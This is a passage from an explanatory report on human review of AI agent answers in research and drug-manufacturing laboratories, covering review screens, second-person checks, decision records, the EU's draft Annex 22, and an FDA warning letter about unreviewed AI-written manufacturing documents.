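This check would fail if the protocol were wrong. For example, if the protocol page still gives 1.25 mL, the agent would flag a researcher who correctly adds 0.25 mL.

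### Making review workable

A reviewer shouldn't have to search for the evidence. The interface in *Attribution Gradients* unfolds the supporting text next to each claim, and its users opened more source papers than users of the simpler tool, who opened a median of two. For a laboratory, the most useful display would also show what the cited passage leaves out. A review screen for the outdated kanamycin answer might look like this:

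| Claim | Source passage | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The stock is **10 mg/mL** | "Kan stock, **10 mg/mL**", written 14 months ago | The inventory lists this bottle at **50 mg/mL** |
| Add **1.25 mL** | none, calculated from the line above | **0.25 mL** with the inventory's value |

Bold type draws the reviewer's attention to the numbers and units, where a small change does the most harm. It would help less if the software also bolded every instrument name and date. Software can fill the last column from the inventory, so that the reviewer has to resolve a conflict rather than just approve a plausible number.

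Steps that cannot be undone, such as thawing the last vial of a cell line, heating the only sample or deleting raw data, deserve a check by a second person. That person should work out the value from the bottle or the current procedure before seeing the agent's answer, because two people who read the same screen can easily make the same mistake. If a researcher gives a single approval for a whole campaign, the check has to come before that approval.

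A laboratory can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch, for example by putting 20 answers with known errors into a practice queue that isn't connected to any instrument. If the reviewers catch 14, they miss about 30% of such errors, and the laboratory shouldn't rely on review alone for anything dangerous.

Finally, somebody has to record who accepted what. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, notes that the statement on AI use that journals request from authors doesn't reveal which decisions the AI influenced. Trattner proposes that researchers also keep a brief record as they work, so that other people can check those decisions. In a laboratory, it could contain:

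- the question and the agent's answer;
- the source passage and its version;
- the name of the person who accepted, changed or rejected the answer, and the time;
- the material and amount that the person actually used.

The last item matters because in the novice trial, 23 people who had used the wrong materials looked right on their request forms. The record would complement the notebook's provenance links, which show where a value came from but not who decided to act on it.

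### Annex 22 and European law

These are good habits for most research laboratories, but companies that make medicines, including their quality-control laboratories, have legal duties under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules meant to ensure that every batch is safe and as described. GMP does not normally apply to a university group preparing growth medium.

The main European text on AI in this field, Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide, was still a consultation draft on November 4, 2026. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it from July to October 2025. According to Bhandari, the draft drew about 1,300 comments, and in February 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final version by the end of the year.

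A final Annex 22 would be guidance. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) explains that EU legislation sets the binding duties, while the guide that contains the annexes helps companies interpret them. Companies still tend to follow the guide closely because inspectors work from it. For veterinary medicines, however, binding regulations replace the guide's GMP provisions from July 16, 2026, as GMP Publishing's *EU: GMP Implementing Regulations for Veterinary Medicinal Products* reports.

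PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models, which "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. So a company couldn't satisfy the draft just by setting its language model to give identical answers to identical inputs.

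In other GMP work, the draft allows language models as long as staff with the right qualifications and training are responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose. An agent that helps a new employee find the cleaning manual would probably qualify, but one that supplies the concentration for a batch-release test would not.

Under clause 3.3, a company that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision has to describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records of the review, and that the review may have to cover every output. For language models in non-critical work, companies "may" consider these principles where they apply. The principles are sensible, and a practice queue with known errors is one way to monitor a reviewer's consistency.

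Clause 4.3 would be harder to meet because it requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The company must therefore know how often its staff currently make mistakes, and few laboratories are likely to have that number for questions about their own records.

The ban on critical uses may not last. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page on its workshop of June 30 and July 1, 2026, notes that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent invented data and wrong recommendations, and what human oversight is still needed with guardrails in place. It also asked whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

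Companies also have to keep up with changes to the documents related to Annex 22. GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide* describes a revised draft of Chapter 4, on documentation, that makes data governance a central requirement and clarifies the rules for electronic records and signatures.

### US regulations and guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied its existing manufacturing regulations to AI. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a small drug maker in Michigan (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records, and had failed to review them properly. It had also sold products without validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors raised this, the owner replied that the requirement had never appeared in the AI agent's output.

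FDA treated the missing review as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the binding regulations on drug manufacturing. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear any output. The letter shows how FDA interprets existing law. Manufacturing Chemist reports that it is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name AI misuse as a manufacturing deficiency. The inspector also found insects and filth in the building, and the company released products without testing them for microbes.

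DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) notes that FDA doesn't prohibit AI help with these tasks. But the owner's reply shows that the reviewer also needs a list of required facts, which here would be the legal requirements the document must cover.

21 CFR Part 11, a binding 1997 regulation, covers electronic records that other FDA rules require. It doesn't mention language models. Companies must validate the systems that hold these records and keep time-stamped audit trails in which a change doesn't obscure the earlier entry. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval. If an agent's answer becomes part of a batch record, a chat log without these features won't be enough.

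FDA's separate, nonbinding advice on AI evidence, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is a draft for companies that use AI results to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The Digital Medicine Society summarizes the draft's method as seven steps, starting with the exact question the model should help answer. How much evidence a company needs depends on how much the model influences the decision and on the consequences of a wrong decision. For example, an agent's answer would carry high risk if it were the only support for a vaccine's storage temperature, but less if stability tests had independently confirmed the temperature.

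FDA and EMA also published ten joint principles for AI in drug development on January 14, 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, reports that they call for a risk-based approach throughout a product's life. These principles are guidance too, so a US drug maker that lets an agent draft a procedure today must first comply with the Part 211 regulations and, for its electronic records, Part 11.
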